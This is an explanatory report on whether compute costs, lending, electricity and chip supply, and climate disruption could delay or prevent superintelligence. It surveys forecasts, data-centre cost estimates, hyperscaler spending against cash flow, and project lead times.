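# Hardware cost, debt financing and climate disruption as limits on when superintelligence arrives

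## What does it mean for a constraint to slow, delay or prevent superintelligence?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying to. Their approach takes a huge amount of computing power, which requires specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run them. AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Lenders supply a growing share of the money.

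Constraints outside the laboratory might hold back superintelligence. Hardware could cost too much, lenders could lose confidence, or the climate and food supply could become too damaged to support the work. How much each of these matters depends on whether it would delay superintelligence by two years or prevent it permanently.

### Compute and what it buys

"Compute" means computing power. Researchers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) or in chips of a standard type. AI companies use it to train models, run experiments and serve users.

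Training produces the model. In the main stage, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips run for weeks or months while the model works through billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data. Experiments are smaller runs that researchers use to test an idea before they risk a big run on it. Serving users, which engineers call inference, takes compute every time somebody asks the model a question, and more when the model works through intermediate steps before answering. All three use the same stock of chips, so a company that runs short has to train a smaller model or turn customers away.

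More compute has meant more capable models because a bigger training run lets a larger model learn from more examples, and such a model picks up patterns that a smaller one misses. Bengio and colleagues attribute the past decade's advances largely to bigger runs. More of the recent gains have come from models that reason for longer, which also takes extra compute, both in training and in use.

The returns have an awkward shape, though. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, tracks capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many tests. Its model assumes that each tenfold rise in training compute adds the same number of points. Ten times the compute buys one step, a hundred times buys two, a thousand times buys three. Anyone who wants steady progress from hardware alone therefore has to keep multiplying the hardware. (Better methods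 add points as well, in the same model, with no increase in training compute. That is the main reason why hardware isn't the whole story.)

### The argument for a limit, and the reply

In its strongest form, the argument for a limit is that AI has improved because developers have multiplied their compute year after year, which also multiplies their spending unless chips get cheaper just as fast. No company's income grows at that pace for long, so spending eventually exceeds income, and investors and lenders have to cover the difference. Lenders want repayment on a schedule, and they can stop lending within weeks if they come to doubt they will get it.

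Growth in compute depends on the physical economy as well as on money. Chip factories need clean water and steady power, power lines and ports need tolerable weather, and people need enough to eat before their governments and savers will fund anything else. If any of these fails, compute stops multiplying. Each step in capability takes ten times the compute of the step before, so progress from hardware then slows to almost nothing.

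The companies building AI could go bankrupt if their loans fall due before the revenue arrives, even if AI is worth the investment in the long run. The argument therefore doesn't depend on AI being useless or overhyped.

Some people who take AI seriously support parts of this argument. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes critics who accept that AI is capable and risky but doubt that there will be a runaway acceleration. They argue that the gains of the last few years came with huge investments of money and computing power, which may not continue. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander expects a worldwide compute bottleneck around 2028. He lists it as one reason AI might arrive late, because better methods may depend on compute more than he had assumed. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that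 bottlenecks in data or energy will make progress slow or plateau before 2030, but just as plausible that progress will continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

The counterargument is that financial limits and climate disruption would delay superintelligence but not prevent it. A crash can bankrupt the owner of a data centre, but the building, the chips, the published methods and the people who know how to use them remain. Someone else buys the chips cheaply and continues the work. On this view, a constraint could prevent superintelligence only if it lasted a very long time or destroyed knowledge as well as wealth.

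Some of the people most worried about superintelligence hold a similar view about deliberate restraint. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published an essay calling for an international deal to put off superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, its authors think that people can slow superintelligence but can't stave it off. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six, told Axios that delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings. So even if the reply is right, the date still matters a good deal. (A planned slowdown and a credit crisis might last equally long and still differ in what people do with the time. The essay wants AI companies to open nearly all of their work to outside checks, and a market crash wouldn't make them do that.)

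### A stop, slower growth and a ceiling

"Slowing AI down" can refer to three different effects, and much of the disagreement between the argument and the reply comes from confusing them.

In a temporary stop, compute stays flat for a while and then resumes growing at its old rate. A credit market panic might cause this. With slower growth, compute keeps rising but at a lower rate from then on, perhaps because hardware or borrowing has become permanently more expensive. With a permanent ceiling, compute never rises above a certain level, perhaps because the world economy can't spare more resources for it.

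Suppose, for illustration, that some goal needs 100 times today's compute. If compute triples every year, developers get there in about 4.2 years. If it grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year, they need about 11.4 years. If growth stops for two years and the tripling then resumes, they need about 6.2 years. In general, compute that grows by a factor of *g* each year reaches *M* times today's level in log *M* / log *g* years.

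The distance to the goal changes the picture:

| Compute the goal needs | Tripling every year | Growing 1.5 times a year | Two-year stop, then tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.1 years | 5.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 100 times today's | 4.2 years | 11.4 years | 6.2 years |
| 10,000 times today's | 8.4 years | 22.7 years | 10.4 years |

The stop delays the goal by two years in every row. Slower growth delays it by 3.6 years in the top row, 7.2 in the middle one and 14.3 at the bottom, because it multiplies the total time to the goal by the same factor (about 2.7 here), so more distant goals are delayed more. At these rates, slower growth causes a longer delay than the two-year stop for any goal that needs more than about 3.6 times today's compute. A crash with a quick recovery may well delay superintelligence less than a lasting rise in the cost of capital.

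A temporary slowdown delays a compute goal by a fixed amount of time, as a shorter complete stop would. If compute normally triples each year but grows only 1.5 times a year for three years, it rises 3.4 times instead of 27. Developers then have one-eighth of the compute they would have had, and once tripling resumes they need about 1.9 years to make up the difference. The delay is 1.9 years however distant the goal is, as long as they don't reach it before the slowdown ends. So for most of the financial troubles considered here, how long they last matters as much as how severe they are.

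The table has no column for the ceiling because a ceiling can't be given a date. If compute levels off at 50 times today's amount, hardware alone will never reach a goal that needs 100 times. But if researchers find methods that halve the compute the goal requires, 50 times is enough. A limit on hardware therefore prevents superintelligence only if methods stop improving or improve too little.

A stop can delay superintelligence by less than its own length if chipmakers keep producing and buyers catch up afterwards, or by more if factories close and companies have to rebuild them. Even in the second year of a stop, nobody can be sure that it isn't a ceiling.

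### When forecasters expect superintelligence

A constraint matters only if it takes hold before developers reach superintelligence. If superintelligence needs ten times today's compute and compute is tripling every year, a lending crash in the third year would come too late. Whether a constraint matters therefore depends a lot on how far away superintelligence is, and as of late 2026 forecasts differ by decades.

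Forecasts differ partly because people are dating different events. At the early end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They mean, roughly, an AI so good at AI research that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human team working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Neither milestone is quite superintelligence, but they expect the first to lead to it quickly, since such a system could work on its own successors. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at a summit in New Delhi that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, according to The News International's *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026).

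Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is a little more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody acts to slow things down, he would be surprised to see nothing close to such a researcher by the end of 2028.

Alexander's dates are later, and his ranges are very wide. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He then adds a median gap of four years before AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. For his most demanding milestone, an AI that could advance technology by a century in a single year, the median gap is ten years. In the scenario he thinks most likely, that kind of superintelligence arrives in the late 2030s.

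Researchers in the wider field gave later dates still. AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading venues, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results from 1,580 of them. Their 50% date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans was 2042. Their 50% date for every occupation becoming automatable was 2098, though the two questions sound nearly the same. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. It collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the progress that has moved other forecasters, and the sample probably has too few people from the leading companies, who publish less than they used to.

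The forecasts are far apart, and they also keep changing. The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2027. That December, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gave the group's new date for superintelligence as 2034. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher dropped from about 2030 to 2027.

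The biggest cause of that last jump was a report by METR, a research group that measures what AI can do. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Under even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model forecasts, made less than three months earlier, a speed-up of that size had less than a 4% chance. But as Mother Jones reports, Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, and when OpenAI published richer data on a similar measure, it found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Lifland and colleagues also tried several other ways of extending recent trends, and most gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These methods share many of the same inputs, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it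 seems.

Recent history favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. "Superforecasters" with strong records in geopolitics underestimated it most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. That is a good reason not to dismiss Altman as a salesman. It is weaker evidence of how forecasters would do in a bust, because money and chips were plentiful throughout those 18 months.

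The early forecasts also deliberately leave out most constraints. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has stated that its dates assume development as fast as is technically feasible. That appears to exclude a credit crunch as well as government intervention, so any delay caused by a credit crunch would be added to the published date.

If superintelligence is a year or two away, only an abrupt shock in the very near future can delay it, and heat or crop failures that worsen over decades would come too late to affect it. If the survey's date of 2042 is more accurate, several credit cycles and considerable warming could happen first. Reaching superintelligence would probably also require more growth in compute, so a lasting fall in the growth rate would delay it by more years.

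## What does frontier AI hardware cost, and how fast can it still grow?

Compute grows when companies spend more on hardware and when each dollar buys more computing power. If a company doubles its spending and compute per dollar rises by 30%, it buys 2.6 times as much new compute. Gains per dollar have been fairly steady for years, but shortages of power, chips or credit can hold back spending. It therefore matters how much companies already spend and how many more times that amount can double.

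### What a gigawatt costs

Companies describe large data centres by the electric power they can draw, and the biggest now draw about a gigawatt (GW), roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. In March 2026 the Anthropic-Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, became the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that it had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, a capacity of 1.1 GW and a cost of $35 billion. (The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, so one newer chip can count as two or more.)

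Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. It converts the upfront cost into a yearly one, at 24% of the purchase price for servers and networking and 13% for the building and its equipment. Including running costs, the total is $8.5 billion a year, 60% of it for servers. These figures imply that the $38 billion splits into roughly $21 billion for servers, $3 billion for networking and $14 billion for the building, power equipment and cooling.

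Other estimates run from $30 billion to $55 billion. Bloomberg priced a hypothetical site near Abilene, Texas, at about $30 billion, according to Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026). That includes $17.1 billion for chips and servers, $3 billion for electrical equipment, $1.7 billion for cooling and a $2.8 billion reserve for overruns. *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis by Lee and Greenbaum (2026), assumes that each chip costs $80,500, including its share of the server, and uses 3,000 watts. A gigawatt can then power about 333,000 chips, which cost $27 billion. The building adds $15 billion and new power plants $2.5 billion. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, puts a site with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips at $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. BGR's *How Much Does It Cost To Build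 A Data Center?* gives the highest estimate, $45–55 billion for hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centres.

| Estimate for one gigawatt | Chips and servers | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, in Exame | $17 billion | $13 billion | $30 billion |
| Epoch AI's cost model | $21 billion | $17 billion | $38 billion |
| Lee and Greenbaum | $27 billion | $17.5 billion | about $44 billion |
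| Foxconn, in Mujtaba | no split | no split | $47 billion |

Much of the disagreement over cost per gigawatt comes from how the gigawatts are counted. In Epoch AI's database of individual sites, the typical cost is $44 billion per gigawatt of power that reaches the servers, but only about $30 billion per gigawatt that the whole facility draws, because cooling and other overheads use some of the power. A Vera Rubin site also costs more per gigawatt than one with the previous generation of chips, but it does more arithmetic with the same power, so a rising price per gigawatt doesn't mean that compute is getting more expensive.

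The smaller items in the budget are still large in absolute terms. A breakdown by the investment firm Bernstein, in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, puts networking at about a tenth of the budget, generators and turbines at 6%, transformers at 5% and backup power supplies at 4%. Any one of these can delay a site whose chips have already arrived.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of a site. At the 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in Epoch's model, electricity for a one-gigawatt site costs about $0.6 billion a year, so doubling its price would add only about 7% to the yearly cost of owning and running the site. A developer can therefore afford to pay a high price for power rather than leave chips idle without it.

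Construction costs per megawatt have risen by an average of 21% since the late-2024 edition of the property firm Cushman & Wakefield's report, according to Exame. Memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, and TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox* cites a near-doubling of contract prices for ordinary memory in the first quarter of 2026. But Nvidia's gross margin on data-centre chips is about 75%, according to Lee and Greenbaum, so competition could bring a large one-time drop in the price of compute without any advance in engineering.

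### A cluster and a training run

Buying a cluster (a large set of connected chips) costs much more than a single training run, because a run uses the cluster for only a few months.

At $8.5 billion a year, using a one-gigawatt site for three months costs about $2.1 billion, or less than 6% of the $38 billion purchase price. The figure depends on how long the IT equipment lasts. Epoch AI calculates that the yearly cost would be $13 billion if the equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven, so three months would cost about $3.3 billion or $1.8 billion, respectively.

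That money would buy a training run of about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, if 700,000 H100-equivalents ran for three months and the run used 30% of each one's 10^15 operations per second. That is over three times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run on Epoch AI's public record at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

A developer with a few billion dollars can afford a huge training run if someone else has already spent tens of billions on the site. The owners of the hardware therefore bear most of the financial risk. Besides the final training run, the developer also has to pay for experiments and for serving users.

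Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the cost of the largest run must have risen nearly fourfold a year. These figures only cover the period up to early 2025 because the leading companies have published little about their training runs since then.

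Cluster prices rose more slowly than computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months in the years up to 2025, growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Epoch AI found that their purchase cost doubled every 13 months, or grew by a factor of 1.9 a year. Computing power per dollar therefore grew about 33% a year, close to the 30% for chips. Since training compute grew faster than the clusters' computing power, developers must also have got more out of each cluster, probably by training for longer, using a larger share of the machines and switching to less precise arithmetic, which is faster.

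None of those extra gains can go on for long. A company can't use more machines than it has on one run, and a model trained for two years would be out of date by the time training finished. If spending stayed flat and only the 30% annual gain remained, a tenfold increase in compute would take almost nine years, compared with two and a half years at a growth rate of 2.5 times a year.

### What companies spend now

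Capital spending (capex) is money that a company puts into long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. One quarter now comes to 84% of what they spent in the whole of 2024, which puts that year at about $250 billion. For 2026 they expect $720–740 billion:

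| Company | Expected capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |

Newmoney's *AI και data centers*, a Greek summary of a Forbes article, puts the large cloud companies' 2025 capital spending at close to $500 billion, though this figure probably covers a slightly wider group. Oracle, the fifth hyperscaler, expects to spend $90–95 billion in its 2027 financial year, up from $55.7 billion, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* calculates that the five companies together spent $230.4 billion in the latest quarter, more than double the amount a year earlier and more than their operations brought in.

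Some of that money goes on things other than AI, and some of the increase is inflation. Meta said one of its forecast increases this year reflected higher component prices. Most of the money still seems to go to compute. An 84% rise in spending, with each dollar buying 30% more compute, should mean about 2.4 times as much new compute. Chip sales give a similar figure. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

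In 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for the H100, growth was about sixfold. Epoch AI sees hints that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before the new Nvidia chips show up in the sales figures. Shipments of Google's in-house chips, called TPUs, are evidence against a slowdown. Those made through its partner Broadcom doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, when they reached the equivalent of 2 million H100s. That quarter's shipments equal about a tenth of all the AI compute that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

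The leading developers are increasing their spending faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

Next year's budgets will be bigger still. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars between the four companies is likely in 2027. That sounds like an acceleration, but it would be a rise of only about 37%. At 30% more compute per dollar, the amount of new compute would grow about 1.8 times rather than 2.5. Even a trillion dollars, then, would leave growth slower than it is now, unless chips improve faster or the companies outspend the forecast. (Investors are less confident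 than the companies. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months, PYMNTS reports.)

### Why bigger projects take longer

Lead time is the gap between a company's decision to add compute and its use of the new capacity. In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that lead times grow with the size of the project, and that this alone will slow AI's growth.

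They argue that larger projects have longer lead times. Below about $30 million, a developer can rent hundreds or a few thousand chips from a cloud company with almost no lead time, sometimes within hours. Between $30 million and $1 billion, it usually has to buy the chips, and negotiation and delivery take about half a year. At around $3 billion, no existing building has enough power, so the developer needs a new data centre, which typically takes one to two years. At $10–30 billion, the data centre may be large enough to need its own power plant, and the lead time grows to two to three years.

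Beyond that, chips run short. A project of around $30 billion requires expanding an existing chip factory (fab). The equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and with installation and tuning the expansion takes about two years. At $300 billion, existing fabs can't make enough chips even with upgrades, and a new fab takes four to five years, including permits. Together, these steps add about one year of lead time for every tenfold increase in project size.

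Longer lead times slow growth because investors want results before they commit more. They would rather pay for a modest increase, wait until the new model is earning money, and then decide again, because a thousandfold increase might turn out to be a waste. If each round takes longer than the last, growth slows even if investors are still interested.

Edelman and Ho apply this to OpenAI, which they thought had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that pace, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With longer lead times, they put the date around 2035.

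A five-year delay may look too large. A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, or 1.8 tenfold steps, and at one extra year per tenfold the delay should surely be under two years. But the extra wait applies to every round of investment on the way up, and the waits add up. Suppose there is a round for each 2.2-fold increase, which used to take one year. Each round adds about a third of a year to the lead time, so the first takes 1.2 years, the second 1.5, the third 1.9 and the fifth 2.5. This simple version reproduces their dates:

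| Value of the developer's compute | At 2.2 times a year | With lengthening lead times |
|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | 2026 | 2026 |
| $73 billion | 2027 | 2028 |
| $160 billion | 2028 | 2030 |
| $350 billion | 2029 | 2032 |
| $1 trillion | 2030 | 2035 |

In this version the total delay is ½ × *a* × *d* × *T*, where *a* is the extra lead time in years for each tenfold increase, *d* is the number of tenfold steps and *T* is how many years the growth would have taken on trend. With *a* = 1, *d* = 1.8 and *T* = 5.3, the delay is 4.9 years. This result depends heavily on *a*, and there isn't much evidence about its value. Edelman and Ho consider it plausible that lead times grow by only four months per tenfold increase, which would cut the delay to about a year and a half.

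This is slower growth rather than a stop or a ceiling, and the growth rate keeps falling. By the time the developer has a trillion dollars' worth of compute, that stock grows by only about a third each year.

### How the forecast has fared in 2026

OpenAI has grown faster than Edelman and Ho assumed. Its president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If its compute triples every year instead of growing 2.2 times, the trillion-dollar mark comes in 2029 on trend and around 2033 with the same lengthening lead times. (At Epoch's price, a trillion dollars would buy about 26 GW of data centres.)

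That corrects the starting pace but provides very little evidence about the delay. The two columns in the table above are only about two months apart at the first step, so a single year could hardly have confirmed or refuted the forecast. How long the big sites actually take is more informative.

AI data centres have been built quickly so far. Epoch AI (2025) reported in November that companies could build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, had no capacity in February 2025 and was projected to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July 2026. Edelman and Ho gave Meta's Hyperion site as an example of a long lead time and expected it in late 2029 or 2030. By June 2026 Epoch AI expected the site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, although Meta hasn't given a clear completion date for the whole site.

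Investors have also funded new hardware sooner than the argument assumes. They lent almost $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic had announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), and much of that lending came before its revenue rose sharply. If lenders fund the next round before seeing the results of the last one, the rounds overlap, and a longer lead time slows growth less.

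But the schedule of future sites shows signs of strain. From August 2024 to May 2026, the record for the largest site doubled every seven months. After Colossus 2 in July 2026, Epoch AI's list has no new record until October 2027, a gap of 15 months. Several very large sites are then due at almost the same time, with Hyperion taking the record in January 2028. From Colossus 2 to Hyperion, the doubling time is about ten months. On the old trend, the record would have reached about 6.5 million H100-equivalents by then, nearly twice Hyperion's expected capacity. The list is incomplete, since Epoch's tracker covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, and a site that starts construction now could still be finished before some of these dates. Still, the slowdown fits Edelman and Ho's prediction that the record would grow more slowly as projects got larger.

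In October, Microsoft cut its expected 2026 spending by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, Fitzgerald reports. Lee and Greenbaum think such delays mostly change when the hardware arrives, not how much the industry builds. They worry more about many projects stalling at once, because investors may then doubt that the revenue will ever come and cut the next round of funding. In May they judged that the industry was closer to harmless delays than to such a funding cut, "though the buffer is not wide".

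### The argument for a slowdown after 2028

Another argument for slower growth, which dates from 2025, rests on money. It starts with how quickly training systems had grown. GPT-4, in 2022, took about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the generation before the H100. The leading models of 2024 took about 100,000 H100s, and the plan for OpenAI's Abilene site in 2026 was 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips. Raw computing power would then have grown about 160-fold in four years, or about 3.5 times a year. (The 2026 part has held up well. Epoch's tracker expected Abilene to reach about a million H100-equivalents in November, very close to what the argument assumed.)

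Only about 1.4 of that yearly factor comes from chips that deliver more computing power per dollar. The rest comes from higher spending, with the cost of the leading training system multiplying by about 2.35 each year. At that rate, the cost would rise from around $25 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2028, which a very rich company might just be able to afford. By 2030 it would reach about $770 billion, which seems out of reach for one company unless AI has become enormously profitable by then.

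Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as chips improve. The compute of the leading systems would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year, another 2,000-fold increase takes until about 2050.

This argument is persuasive because so much recent growth has come from gains that can happen only once. A company can raise its data-centre spending from a small part of its income to all of it, but then it has nothing left to add. AI chips can displace phone and laptop chips on the most advanced production lines, but after that their supply grows only as fast as fab capacity. Cutting Nvidia's margins to nearly nothing would perhaps halve the cost of a cluster, but would leave almost no margin to cut further.

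The 2050 date is probably too pessimistic even if AI disappoints. Spending wouldn't stay perfectly flat, because businesses would still be adopting existing AI. If investment grew by 10% a year, compute would grow about 1.55 times a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years instead of 22. But chips may improve more slowly once sales level off, because chipmakers fund their research from sales.

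Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives a similar warning with more recent numbers. Epoch AI expects total AI capital spending to be perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, close to 1% of the world economy. Once a developer can no longer take a bigger share of the supply, its compute can keep growing fourfold a year only if that spending more than doubles every year. Even doubling would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI has started to speed up economic growth dramatically. It still doesn't expect progress to hit a "wall" in 2029, because a constant budget adds chips every year and the chips keep getting better.

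Both versions depend on how much AI earns. If its revenue keeps multiplying, spending that looks absurd in 2026 may be affordable in 2029, and growth would then be limited by the world's supply of electricity and chips rather than by money. Compute can keep growing at its recent pace only if AI becomes one of the world's largest industries by the late 2020s.

### How much room is left before 2030

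Epoch AI has also made the more optimistic case that growth can physically continue to 2030, and that power and chip supply are the first limits it will meet. One reason for optimism is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. With the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, the share is still probably under half. The rest runs advertising and recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, image generators and biology research, among other things.

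A developer can therefore grow faster than the chip supply by outbidding other users. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal moved chips to a company willing to pay more for them, without adding to the total supply.

Suppose the three companies start with a quarter of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year. If the world total triples annually, as it did in 2025, they would hold all of it after about 4.8 years, in late 2030. If the total grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year, the rate for new chips since 2024, they would reach that point after about three years, at the end of 2028. In practice they would hit limits sooner, because other users won't give up all their compute, and the last to hold out will be those who can pay the most.

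So this gain, too, can happen only once. It gives the leading developers two to four more years of very fast growth and, until it runs out, hides any slowdown across the industry. It would also soften a shortage for the best-funded companies, which could keep growing while everybody else went without.

Electricity is already short in places. The US will have 8 GW less than its data centres need in 2026, and buyers have reserved the available gas turbines through 2029, according to Newmoney. The price of land with a power connection in the main American markets rose 51% over the year, Exame reports. Better chips ease the shortage. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for compute every seven, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so compute per watt has grown about 40% a year.

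Electricity supply may not grow fast enough for the spending plans. The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. The increase equals 53 GW of constant demand, enough for perhaps 65 one-gigawatt sites at the usage rates in Epoch's cost model. But the $7.6 trillion of spending between 2026 and 2031 in Lee and Greenbaum's baseline would buy about 170 GW of capacity at the prices they assume. Even if a third of that only replaced old chips, the rest would need far more electricity than the increase the agency expects. Lee and Greenbaum work from forecasts of Nvidia's sales, while the agency accounts for supply chain bottlenecks, and either forecast could be wrong. If the agency is roughly right, much of the money will be spent late or not at all.

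Developers can partly get around the grid by generating power on site, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis, but a chip shortage is harder to get around. The memory maker SK Hynix has warned that high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, may stay scarce until 2030, and the market researcher TrendForce expects most of the near-term increase in supply to come from better use of existing factories, according to TechRadar.

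Memory makers have reason to be careful about building new fabs. The memory market collapsed in 2023, and SK Hynix alone had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won. A fab that opens just as demand falls could cause the next loss, so they are expanding in stages despite the shortage. If a new fab takes the four to five years that Edelman and Ho give, anyone who wants its chips in 2030 or 2031 has to commit to it about now.

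## How is the hardware paid for, and how much of the money is borrowed?

Companies have to pay for a data centre years before the hardware earns the money back. In *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp of the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business writes that the largest technology companies funded most of this spending from their own operations through 2024. By the third quarter of 2026, the five hyperscalers were spending $230 billion on capital projects, more than the $199 billion in cash that their businesses brought in. They covered the difference with savings, loans and money from new shareholders.

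The hyperscalers still pay for most of their own hardware, but outside money pays for much of the hardware that they and the AI developers rent from other companies.

### When spending overtook cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it pays for investment. Free cash flow is what remains after capital spending. When free cash flow is negative, the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell new shares.

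In June 2026, Epoch AI compared the five companies' combined capital spending with their combined operating cash flow, using their filings with the US securities regulator. It fitted a steady growth rate to each quarterly total from the second quarter of 2023, just after GPT-4 came out, to the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

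At those rates, spending multiplies by 1.70 each year and cash flow by 1.23, so spending as a share of cash flow grows by a factor of 1.70 / 1.23, or 1.38. Companies that spend 80% of their cash flow reach 100% in log(1 / 0.8) / log(1.38) = 0.69 years, or about eight months. A year after that, they spend 138% of their cash flow, so more than a quarter of their spending must come from other sources.

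The date depends a little on the method. Starting the cash-flow trend at different points between early 2022 and mid-2023 puts the crossing anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026, and adjusting for seasonality delays it by about a quarter. Epoch AI presents the result as an extrapolation rather than a forecast because AI could start to raise cash flow faster than before.

The third-quarter accounts are a fairly good test:

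| Company | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Free cash flow | When Epoch AI's trends crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $42.4 billion | $75.9 billion | −$33.5 billion | Mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | Early 2027 |
| Meta | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | $58.0 billion | $39.4 billion | +$18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |
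| Oracle (June to August) | $23.1 billion | $28.5 billion | −$5.4 billion | Before June 2026 |
| All five | $198.6 billion | $230.1 billion | −$31.5 billion | Third quarter of 2026 |

CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026), which relays an analysis by Binance Research, gives nearly identical totals. The five companies spent 116% of their cash flow in the third quarter, so Epoch AI's date for the group was right, if perhaps slightly late. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, put their spending for the first nine months of the year at $556.9 billion and their cash flow at $542.9 billion. That was the first time spending had exceeded cash flow in data going back to 2011. Excluding the third quarter, they spent about 95% of their cash flow, so spending overtook cash flow around the middle of the year. Cash flow grew 29%,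 faster than Epoch AI's trend, but spending doubled.

The predicted dates for individual companies were less accurate. Cai and Sriram (2026), in *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*, report that Alphabet's cash flow turned negative in the second quarter, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. That was three quarters earlier than predicted. The third quarter was worse, and ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) attributes the shortfall to capital spending.

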